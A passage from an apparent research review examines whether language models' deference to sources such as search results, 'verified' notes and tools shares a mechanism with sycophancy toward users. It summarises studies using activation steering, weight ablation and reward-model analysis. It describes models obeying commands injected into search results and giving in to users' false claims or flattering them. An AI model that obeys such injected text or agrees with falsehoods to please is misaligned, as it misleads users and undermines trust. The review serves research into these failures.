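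Later training can teach that distinction with the same methods. Wallace and colleagues used human feedback. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts direct preference optimisation to a five-level ranking and treats violations at the top as the most serious. This version resolved conflicts more accurately than the standard one and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less likely to obey unauthorised text, depending on which answers it rewards.

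Training a model to resist injected commands might still make users like it slightly less. After the *IH-Challenge* training, GPT-5-Mini's score on a measure of the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66% on typical ChatGPT questions. Both drops are small, and narrow training can change a model's style for many reasons, so they are weak evidence that users prefer a model that obeys injected commands more readily.

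A different side effect concerns trust in tools. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested whether developers can make untrusted text safer by presenting it as a tool result, which should give it the lowest rank. Models sometimes inverted the ranking instead. The paper speculates that models learn to trust tools because tool results are usually true in training. The top results of a web search, or the output of a short program, are often more accurate than the user or the model's memory. A model that learns to believe tools might also become more willing to obey them.

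Training against injections does little to discourage that belief. In one of Wallace's examples, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. One search result contains a malicious command, and the next gives the score. The ideal answer ignores the command and reports the score as fact. If the score were wrong, the model would repeat the error, a gap that Kumar and Chopra pointed out.

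## Is deferring to a source the same process as agreeing with the user?

Training a model to resist injected commands doesn't stop it from believing a wrong basketball score on a web page. Training against sycophancy may not stop it either, because that teaches the model to question the user, and the score comes from someone else. But it would help if the model believes the page through the same process that makes it agree with a user. In that case, training for user approval could explain deference to sources as well as sycophancy, since a habit of agreeing to please users could spread to everything else the model reads.

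Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Kumar and Chopra conclude that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are separate failures that need separate tests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, conclude that agreeing with the user is one case of a general tendency to revise answers in response to whatever the prompt contains.

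### The same wrong answer from a source and from a user

Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. Either a note above the question credited the wrong answer to "the verified source", or a user who claimed to be an expert said they were "pretty sure" it was right.

The table shows how often the source's note flipped a correct answer. The last column shows how much the user raised the share of wrong answers, as a percentage of how much the source raised it.

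| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source (%) | User's effect relative to the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5 | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.9 | 75% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8 | About the same |
| GPT-OSS | 65.4 | 26% |
| Gemma-4 | 62.9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.9 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6 | Neither had an effect |

The note flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. In four of those seven, the user had far less influence than the source. Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 followed the user nearly as readily as the source, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both. Gemini-3.1-Pro ignored both. The scoring method could parse only 77% of Gemini's answers, but that share was the same with and without the note, so the scoring probably didn't miss many flips. Gemini is also a trained assistant, so assistant training doesn't inevitably make a model defer to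 a "verified" label.

Confident wording alone had a modest effect. With no note, Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer to 10% of questions. This rose to about 13% when "one source" suggested that answer might be right, 21% when the note strongly suggested it, and 67% when a verified source gave it.

Kumar and Chopra later removed the difference in wording by quoting the same claim in both versions and attributing it to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". GPT-OSS still preferred the wrong answer more often when it came from the source, but the gap was 50 points, compared with 86.5 for the original style of wording. The gap narrowed even though the user no longer claimed to be an expert, so wording probably accounted for much of the original gap.

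The position of the endorsement also mattered. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when the endorsement was in a note above the question, 41% when it was in a retrieved document, and 27% when it was in the system message. The other three models in this test also followed the note most. System messages have the highest rank for instructions, so models evidently don't use the same ranking to decide what to believe. But the note was also closest to the question, which may explain why models followed it most.

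### Users, strangers, experts and lookup tools

Shapira and colleagues compared more kinds of speaker. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) difficult exam questions, and kept the ones each model answered correctly. Another model picked the most plausible wrong option for each question. The researchers then attributed that option to the user ("I believe the answer is B"), a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work, or several independent sources. They also had the models call a lookup tool that returned the wrong option.

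Models changed some answers in response to every kind of speaker. Users had more influence than strangers but much less than credible sources. If models deferred mainly to please the user, they should have followed the user most. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as right 90% of the time rather than 50% or 20%.

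Models were especially likely to follow an answer from the lookup tool. But most were nearly as likely to follow it when the user only said that a tool had returned it, which a user can easily make up.

A model might still agree with the user because the user will see its answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount either way. The researchers confirmed that the models understood the difference by using comprehension questions and a side task in which the best choice depended on who received the reply.

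This is good evidence that the models weren't trying to please the user at that moment, but approval may still have played a part in teaching them to agree. If training had rewarded a model thousands of times for agreeing with people, it could keep agreeing even when there was no one to please. Tying the score to correctness also removed much of the incentive to please in both conditions.

### Do the two behaviours rise and fall together?

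Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answer to each, so that half of all the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would do well on a test that contained only false suggestions, but it also rejected many correct ones.

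A model that is surer of its answers will resist both users and sources, so differences between models can't show that agreeing with the user and deferring to a source share a cause. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested each model with and without a system message that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. The message didn't mention other sources, but it made the models follow reliable sources less as well. Models that became less deferential to the user by a larger amount also tended to show a larger drop for the source, with a correlation of 0.87 in the four models.

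Kumar and Chopra's results show that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user don't always occur together. In Grok-4.20, the user's claim raised the share of wrong answers by 0.8 percentage points, while the source's note raised it by 79.6. Post-training may have taught Grok to resist users without changing its trust in sources, but the experiment didn't compare Grok with an earlier version.

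### Removing one direction at a time

Two behaviours can be correlated even if they depend on different parts of a model. A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see which behaviours change.

As a model reads, each layer of its network represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. An activation can be treated as a point in space, so the difference between two activations has a direction. Kumar and Chopra computed a "source direction" by averaging a model's activations over prompts in which the source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracting the average over prompts with no endorsement. They computed a "user direction" in the same way from prompts in which the user endorsed the wrong answer.

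*Projection removal* deletes the part of an activation that lies along a direction:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives h · v, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Multiplying h · v by v gives the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that part to subtract, with an α of 1 removing all of it.

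Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (5, 5), and the direction were v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v is 3 + 4 = 7, and 7v is (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting 7v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The model then computes its answer from h′.

The table shows how removing each direction changed the rate at which three models followed a wrong endorsement, in percentage points.

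| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most source deference in place in all three models. It is less clear that removing the source direction leaves agreement with the user in place. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced that agreement at least as much as removing the user direction did.

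As a control, Kumar and Chopra removed a direction that represents the model's general assistant persona. This changed very little in these three models. In OLMo-2, it cut source deference by 70 points, about as much as removing the source direction, so they drew no conclusion from that model. Gemma-4 followed verified sources readily, but no direction they tried reliably controlled this.

The source and user directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.995 (1 means identical directions). In GPT-OSS, where the similarity was 0.995, removing the user direction leaves only about a tenth of the source direction's length, yet the model still followed the source. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer and that the small remainder carries the effect of who it was, but they haven't isolated the shared part to check.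 High similarity is also weak evidence of a shared process. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found similarities of 0.6 to 0.9 between directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, even after shuffling the labels.

In a second, more direct test of the remainder, Kumar and Chopra took the difference between activations for source and user endorsements, removed what the two had in common, and added the result to the model's activations without changing the prompt. Shifting the activations for a source's claim towards those for a user's claim lowered GPT-OSS's rate of preferring the wrong answer by 30.5 points, and the reverse shift on a user's claim raised it by 32. Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 showed the same pattern, and shifting towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between source and user.

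These activations may represent how reliable the speaker sounds rather than whether the speaker is a source or the user. The prompts compared a verified expert source with a plain user, so the speakers differed in both ways. To separate the two, researchers would need to add prompts with a verified user and an unverified source.

Another of their experiments suggests that the two processes share something. They added a direction fitted to source endorsements while a user kept repeating a false assumption. This raised the share of conversations in which Qwen3.5 gave in from 45% to 63%, and for GPT-OSS from 39% to 91%. Part of the GPT-OSS increase may be malfunction, since in one conversation it fell into repetitive loops and the judge counted its failure to correct the user as giving in.

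### Where the correct answer gets lost

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) traces how a hint affects a model's answer from layer to layer. The study used medical exam questions with hints attributed to the same four ranks that Mammen and colleagues used, from first-year student to board-certified physician. A physician's wrong hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama 3.1, 29% in Qwen3 and 34% in Gemma 2. Wrong hints reduced accuracy less as the rank fell.

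The *logit lens* reads a model's provisional answer at each layer by treating that layer's activation as if it were the final layer's. The hint made no visible difference in the early layers, whoever gave it. The physician's wrong answer overtook the right one at layer 17 in Llama, layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen3. Wrong answers from lower ranks never overtook the right one. Rank therefore changed the strength of the effect but not the layers where it occurred.

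Joswin and colleagues also trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the correct answer from a model's activations, on prompts without hints. On questions where Gemma followed the physician, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the critical layer, below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions where Gemma resisted, the probes still worked. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model.

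The evidence doesn't show that the correct answer is lost. A probe that does much worse than guessing is probably detecting the hinted answer where the correct one used to be. The correct answer could survive in another form, which a probe trained only on prompts without hints might not detect. One of the paper's examples suggests that it does. Gemma reasoned step by step about a patient with untreated diabetes and worked out the right urine values with or without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that contradicted those values.

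They also measured how the physician's hint changed the activations for each question, then added that change when the model answered the same question without a hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. The average change across questions reproduced at most 7%, so they argue that authority isn't a general signal to "trust more". But each question's change includes information about which answer the hint named, and averaging over many questions would blur that information. An average direction might still weaken hints already in the prompt, as it did for Kumar and Chopra and for Mammen and colleagues, who subtracted one. Blurring doesn't fully explain the result, though, because adding the average difference between a physician's hint and a student's also failed to make students' hints stronger.

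All these hints came from third parties. The experiment shows where a stated rank takes effect in the network, but not whether a user's opinion takes effect in the same place.

### Removing a thousand weights

Activations change with every prompt. Shapira and colleagues instead altered two models' *weights*, or parameters, which stay fixed after training. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they collected 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. They then estimated how much setting each weight to zero would discourage those replies:

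score = −w × (∂ℓ/∂w), averaged over the examples

Here w is the weight and ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and −w is the change that would bring the weight to zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, out of billions, to zero.

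On new questions, Llama's rate of giving in to the user fell from 57% to 38%, and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The altered models did about as well as before on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming. They could also still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they were still using what they read.

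But they also responded less to reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned one. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the endorsed answer.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
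| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The method reduced the influence of the user's wrong suggestions on Llama by 35%, but it reduced the influence of good corrections from reliable sources by 53%. For Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. The method therefore made Qwen more selective and Llama less selective.

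Shapira and colleagues then chose a second set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. It shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, about 85% of the weights were the same in Llama and 70% in Qwen. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1%. The two behaviours clearly use some of the same weights, but their sets overlap much less than two sets chosen for the same behaviour.

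Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar overlap in four small models. They listed the 50 neurons most involved in giving in to a user and the 50 most involved in accepting a reference note. On one set of questions, the two lists shared 32 to 45 neurons.

In Llama, these shared weights may mainly carry a named answer from the prompt into the reply. Removing them cut the effect of claims that named an answer by 35% to 53%, but cut the effect of doubts that named no answer by only 11% to 17%. In Qwen, the response to doubts fell about as much as the response to named answers, so its weights must do more than carry over a named answer.

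Removing the weights did not consistently reduce flattery or excessive validation of users' opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) also separated false agreement from praise inside models. Approval may therefore better explain why models flatter people than why they accept people's factual mistakes.

### Separate directions, shared weights

The conclusions of the two main studies conflict more than their results do. A model could use one set of weights to register an endorsement from anyone and another to determine how much it counts. Damaging the first set would weaken deference to everyone, while removing the information about the speaker would mostly affect deference to one kind of speaker. The partial overlap in weights fits this account, and so do two directions that are nearly parallel but have different effects. Nobody has tested this account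 in a single model, however. Kumar and Chopra's models had at least 20 billion parameters, and Shapira and colleagues removed weights from models with 7 and 8 billion.

Projection removal can show that a model's answer depends on a difference between two cues at a particular layer, but not that the model processes the cues separately throughout. Removing weights shows that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user need some of the same parts of the model, but removing a better-chosen set of weights might still affect only one behaviour. Probes and the logit lens show what researchers can read from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses or retains.

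Most of these experiments also gave the models little or no room to reason. Lee asked models "Are you sure?" after they had answered, and limited their replies to either 96 or 1,024 tokens. With the short limit, a probe trained to predict when Qwen3-4B would correct a wrong answer also helped to predict when it would abandon a right one. The probe didn't help with this second prediction under the long limit, which let the model finish its reasoning. Shapira and colleagues asked only for an option letter, so they may have found more overlap than they would have in models that reason before answering.

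If agreeing with users and deferring to sources both rely on a step that registers any endorsement of a claim, rewarding a model for agreeing with users may strengthen that step and make the model defer more to sources too. But the step could also exist before this training, since Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt.

### What happens when developers reduce sycophancy

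Reducing sycophancy can leave source deference intact. The best evidence is that removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 16 to 42 points but source deference by at most 11. Kumar and Chopra also steered the models along a standard sycophancy direction, which reduced source deference by only 3 to 17 points. That test is less informative because the steering barely reduced sycophancy, lowering agreement with the user by less than 3 points.

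There is more evidence that the treatment can make models reject valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one. On one set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 give in 33 points less often, but it also accepted corrections backed by a reference note about 50 points less often. Every training example rewarded the model for keeping its answer, so it could succeed by never changing one. The trade-off didn't appear on questions about little-known people and things, where the same training cut giving in by 42 points and Llama accepted about 10 points more corrections. Adding examples in which good evidence should change the answer reduced the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

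Other methods have had similar side effects. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. The users said they were not sure, which gave the models some reason to hesitate. The paper's own method, which trains how a model reasons, raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%, and the models still resisted sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also reduced its agreement with *correct* statements of fact, by 30% with neutrally worded prompts and 3% with casual ones.

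Reducing source deference directly could have the same drawback. Kumar and Chopra removed a general authority direction from Qwen3.5, after which it followed a wrong source on 5% of trivia questions, down from 43%. They had fitted that direction to both right and wrong endorsements, and they did not check whether the model still accepted right ones. A model altered this way might keep giving a museum's old closing time even when a source correctly reports the new hours.

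## What does preference training reward?

According to the approval explanation, preference training teaches models to defer because judges like deferential answers. Well-established mathematics explains how a mild preference among judges can become a strong habit in a model. It is less clear whether judges prefer deferential answers in the first place.

### From a judge's choice to a model's habit

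To turn judges' choices into scores for a reward model, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out like this:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either answer, and if A's reward is higher by 1, the judge chooses A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

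Reinforcement learning then limits how far the assistant can drift, which keeps it away from odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. It maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β (beta) sets how much that distance costs. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

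where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the starting model defers to a wrong source 20% of the time, deferring answers have a reward advantage of 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of deferring by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the model now defers 65% of the time.

A weaker preference can have the same effect if β is smaller. If judges choose the deferring answer only 55% of the time, its advantage is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the rate again rises from 20% to 65%.

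The idealised formula also implies that preference training can amplify deference but not create it. It multiplies existing probabilities, so a model that never defers would never start, and one that defers 1% of the time would reach only 7% in the first example. The formula treats each prompt separately, but in real training every answer depends on the same parameters. Rewarding a model for agreeing with users about poetry could therefore change how it responds to a search result about museums, and the formula doesn't predict by how much. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimisation, which aims for the same solution.

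### Do judges prefer answers that agree with the user?

Most later work on this question starts from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that five assistants of the time easily gave in to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies.

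GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which reply crowdworkers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

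Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model rated the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

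The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it looks. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, as rated by another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. Claude 2's reward model may have scored the endorsements higher because they were fuller and better written, not because they agreed.

Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers followed users' wrong suggestions less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and fitted its feedback to their tastes. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

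In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, this time taking account of whether the user was right. An AI grader rated how far each reply agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from users of an open website) and Community Alignment (judgements from people in five countries). The table shows how often the preferred reply was the one that agreed more with the user, with gaps in percentage points.

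| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more (%) | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Both agreed equally (%) | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Preferred reply agreed less (%) | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap between more and less | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

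Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right, as a helpful assistant should. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured agreement even more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid.

Even a 59% preference could matter after training, since the formula raises a 20% rate to 34% when β is 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model might also learn a general link between agreement and reward from examples in which agreeing was correct. They didn't train a model on these datasets, so they couldn't check whether that happens.

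Replacing human judges with AI doesn't reliably remove the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to flatter the user, with openings such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, while three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose it 75% to 85% of the time. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge compared answers using Anthropic's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the judge's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

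Written marking schemes can introduce the same bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy, that they thought were likely to favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write marking schemes for them. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with these schemes wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for schemes that rewarded the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral one. The gap between the chosen values and their opposites grew throughout the 1,000 training steps, but it was only three points even though the values were chosen to produce it. Values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

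### When does training amplify the bias?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved exactly when optimising a reward makes a model agree with false claims more often. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For any prompt,

change in the rate of agreeing = Cov[agrees, exp(reward ÷ β)] ÷ average of exp(reward ÷ β)

"Agrees" is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance and the average are both calculated over the starting model's answers. In the example above, the covariance is 1.02 and the average is 2.28. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.45, which is the rise from 20% to 65%.

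Because an answer either agrees or doesn't, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov = p(1 − p) × (average of exp(reward ÷ β) for agreeing answers − the same average for correcting answers)

Here p is the starting model's rate of agreeing. The first part, p(1 − p), is close to zero when the model almost never agrees, so this kind of training should have little effect on answers it already holds firmly.

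The second part determines whether agreement increases or decreases. When training is gentle (large β), agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Stronger training gives more weight to the best-scoring answers, which can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 4. Correcting answers have the higher average reward, so gentle training favours them. With β at 1, however, the few agreeing answers that score 4 get so much weight (exp(4) is about 55) that agreement becomes more common.

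Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia then trace the learned reward to the judges' preferences. They compute the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over every such pair of answers. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the judges' bias towards agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

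Judges can prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still disfavor it on average. If they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average preference for agreeing is negative, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. A few falsehoods that judges reliably reject could therefore protect a reward model from a mild, widespread bias toward agreement.

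The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers also selected the highest-scoring answer from sets of candidates. Larger sets increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theorem predicts.

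The experiment confirms that a biased reward can amplify sycophancy, but the same reward model discourages it on most prompts. The overall effect depends on which prompts developers train on, and may also depend on who judges the answers. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when people judge replies to their own questions, since they may believe the mistake they are judging. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people do this, fits the conjecture, although the three datasets differ in many other ways.

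They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate, and it changes the rest of the training as little as possible. In the example it would be 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves the model deferring 20% of the time, as it did before. They didn't test the correction, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

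Using the penalty in training would require a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect training towards its other biases. The penalty covers only the user's claims, so it would not apply to an answer that defers to another source, for example by copying a mistake from a web page.

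### Why hesitant answers score badly

Reward models also respond to how certain an answer sounds. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking, with questions on mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers compared answers beginning "The answer is" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

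A correct answer is arguably better without a hedge, so some penalty for hedging is reasonable. But all five models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one, even though admitting doubt would have made the mistake less harmful.

As in Ni's experiment on notes in a prompt, the comparison has no emphatic version, so it can't distinguish a penalty for doubt from a reward for certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had already tested all three styles on an older reward model. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hesitant ones scored −1.86. They found a weaker version of the pattern in the human judgements behind that reward model. Hedges and expressions of certainty were both slightly more common in the texts people rejected than in those they chose, at 5.02% against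 4.47% for hedges and 2.95% against 2.72% for certainty.

Numerical confidence scores seem to work differently from confidence expressed in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added different confidence scores out of ten to copies of the same answer. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. Assistants that had been through preference training also gave their own answers higher confidence scores than the fine-tuned models they came from did. When the researchers retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence only on good answers, the assistants trained with it became less overconfident. This is good evidence that the reward partly caused the overconfidence.

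Technical language is another way to sound like an authority. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Reward models trained on that data favoured answers with added jargon much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority about those answers more than half the time. The reward models had therefore amplified a slight preference before any assistant was trained on them.

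The hedging bias is fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found a direction for hedging in the reward models' activations and subtracted it, which greatly reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on a general test. The same method failed for agreement with the user. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, a user's wrong suggestion led them to favour the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers could not reduce this effect without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Assistants trained against sycophancy often had the same difficulty.

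### From sounding certain to trusting what sounds certain

In preference training, a reward model scores the assistant's answer. If hedges lower the score, training makes them rarer in answers, whatever the prompt contains. This does not by itself make the model more likely to adopt a claim from a web page that sounds confident. That would require answers that adopt the page's claim to score higher than answers that reject it, and by a larger margin when the page sounds confident.

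Preference training could reward deference indirectly. A model that disagrees with a page may do so tentatively ("The page says five, but it might be six"), while one that copies the page can be blunt. If judges take off 1 point for the hedge, the numbers are the same as in the first example, and deference rises from 20% to 65% even though the judges had no opinion of the page. The effect disappears if the model states its own answer just as bluntly.

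References could have a similar effect, because an answer based on a page, unlike one from memory, has something to cite. Lukassen and colleagues mention an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which fake references swayed both human judges and models. But most of the judges that Lukassen's team tested marked answers down for invented references, so the effect would depend on the judge.

A model might also use the same internal features to write confidently and to recognise confidence in others' writing. Training that strengthened those features for writing could then change how the model reads. Mammen and colleagues found that models represent an expert's title and an expert's style in partly the same way, which makes it plausible that writing and reading share features too, but they didn't study how training affects this.

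Researchers could test any of this by training two copies of one model on prompts without documents, using rewards that differ only in how they treat hedges. They would then show both copies the same confident and hesitant notes and compare how much each note changed the answer. None of these studies did so. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues and Leng and colleagues measured how certain the assistants sounded, and Fein and colleagues say they did not examine whether the biases pass from reward models into assistants. The JudgeBiasBench tests also concern which answers a judge prefers. They cover authority and assertiveness, according to *BiasReducer* (2026), and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used them to show that even strong reward models are susceptible to several biases.

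Assistants discount hesitant claims in what they read but don't reliably trust emphatic ones more. The human judgements behind reward models follow the same pattern, so preference training could have passed it on. But hesitant claims also deserve less trust. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' tests of nine models, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time and hesitant ones 32%. A model could have learned to discount hesitant claims from any body of text in which hesitant people are more often wrong.

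### Does training models to use documents make them defer?

Developers also have a reason to reward deference to sources openly. A company that supplies its current price list wants the assistant to quote those prices, even if the model learned different ones earlier. This training, often called *grounding*, teaches a model to base its answers on the text it receives.

Some of this training uses deliberately falsified documents. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) took passages from two collections of reading and trivia questions and replaced the name that answered each question with another of the same type, such as one city with another. The resulting 99,094 examples, in which the passage contradicts what a model is likely to know, are meant to train models to follow the passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes training on similar examples to make a model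 rely on retrieved text over its own memory. This training involves no approval from users, yet a model that learns from it gives up a correct answer because a document contradicts it, which is close to the definition of source deference.

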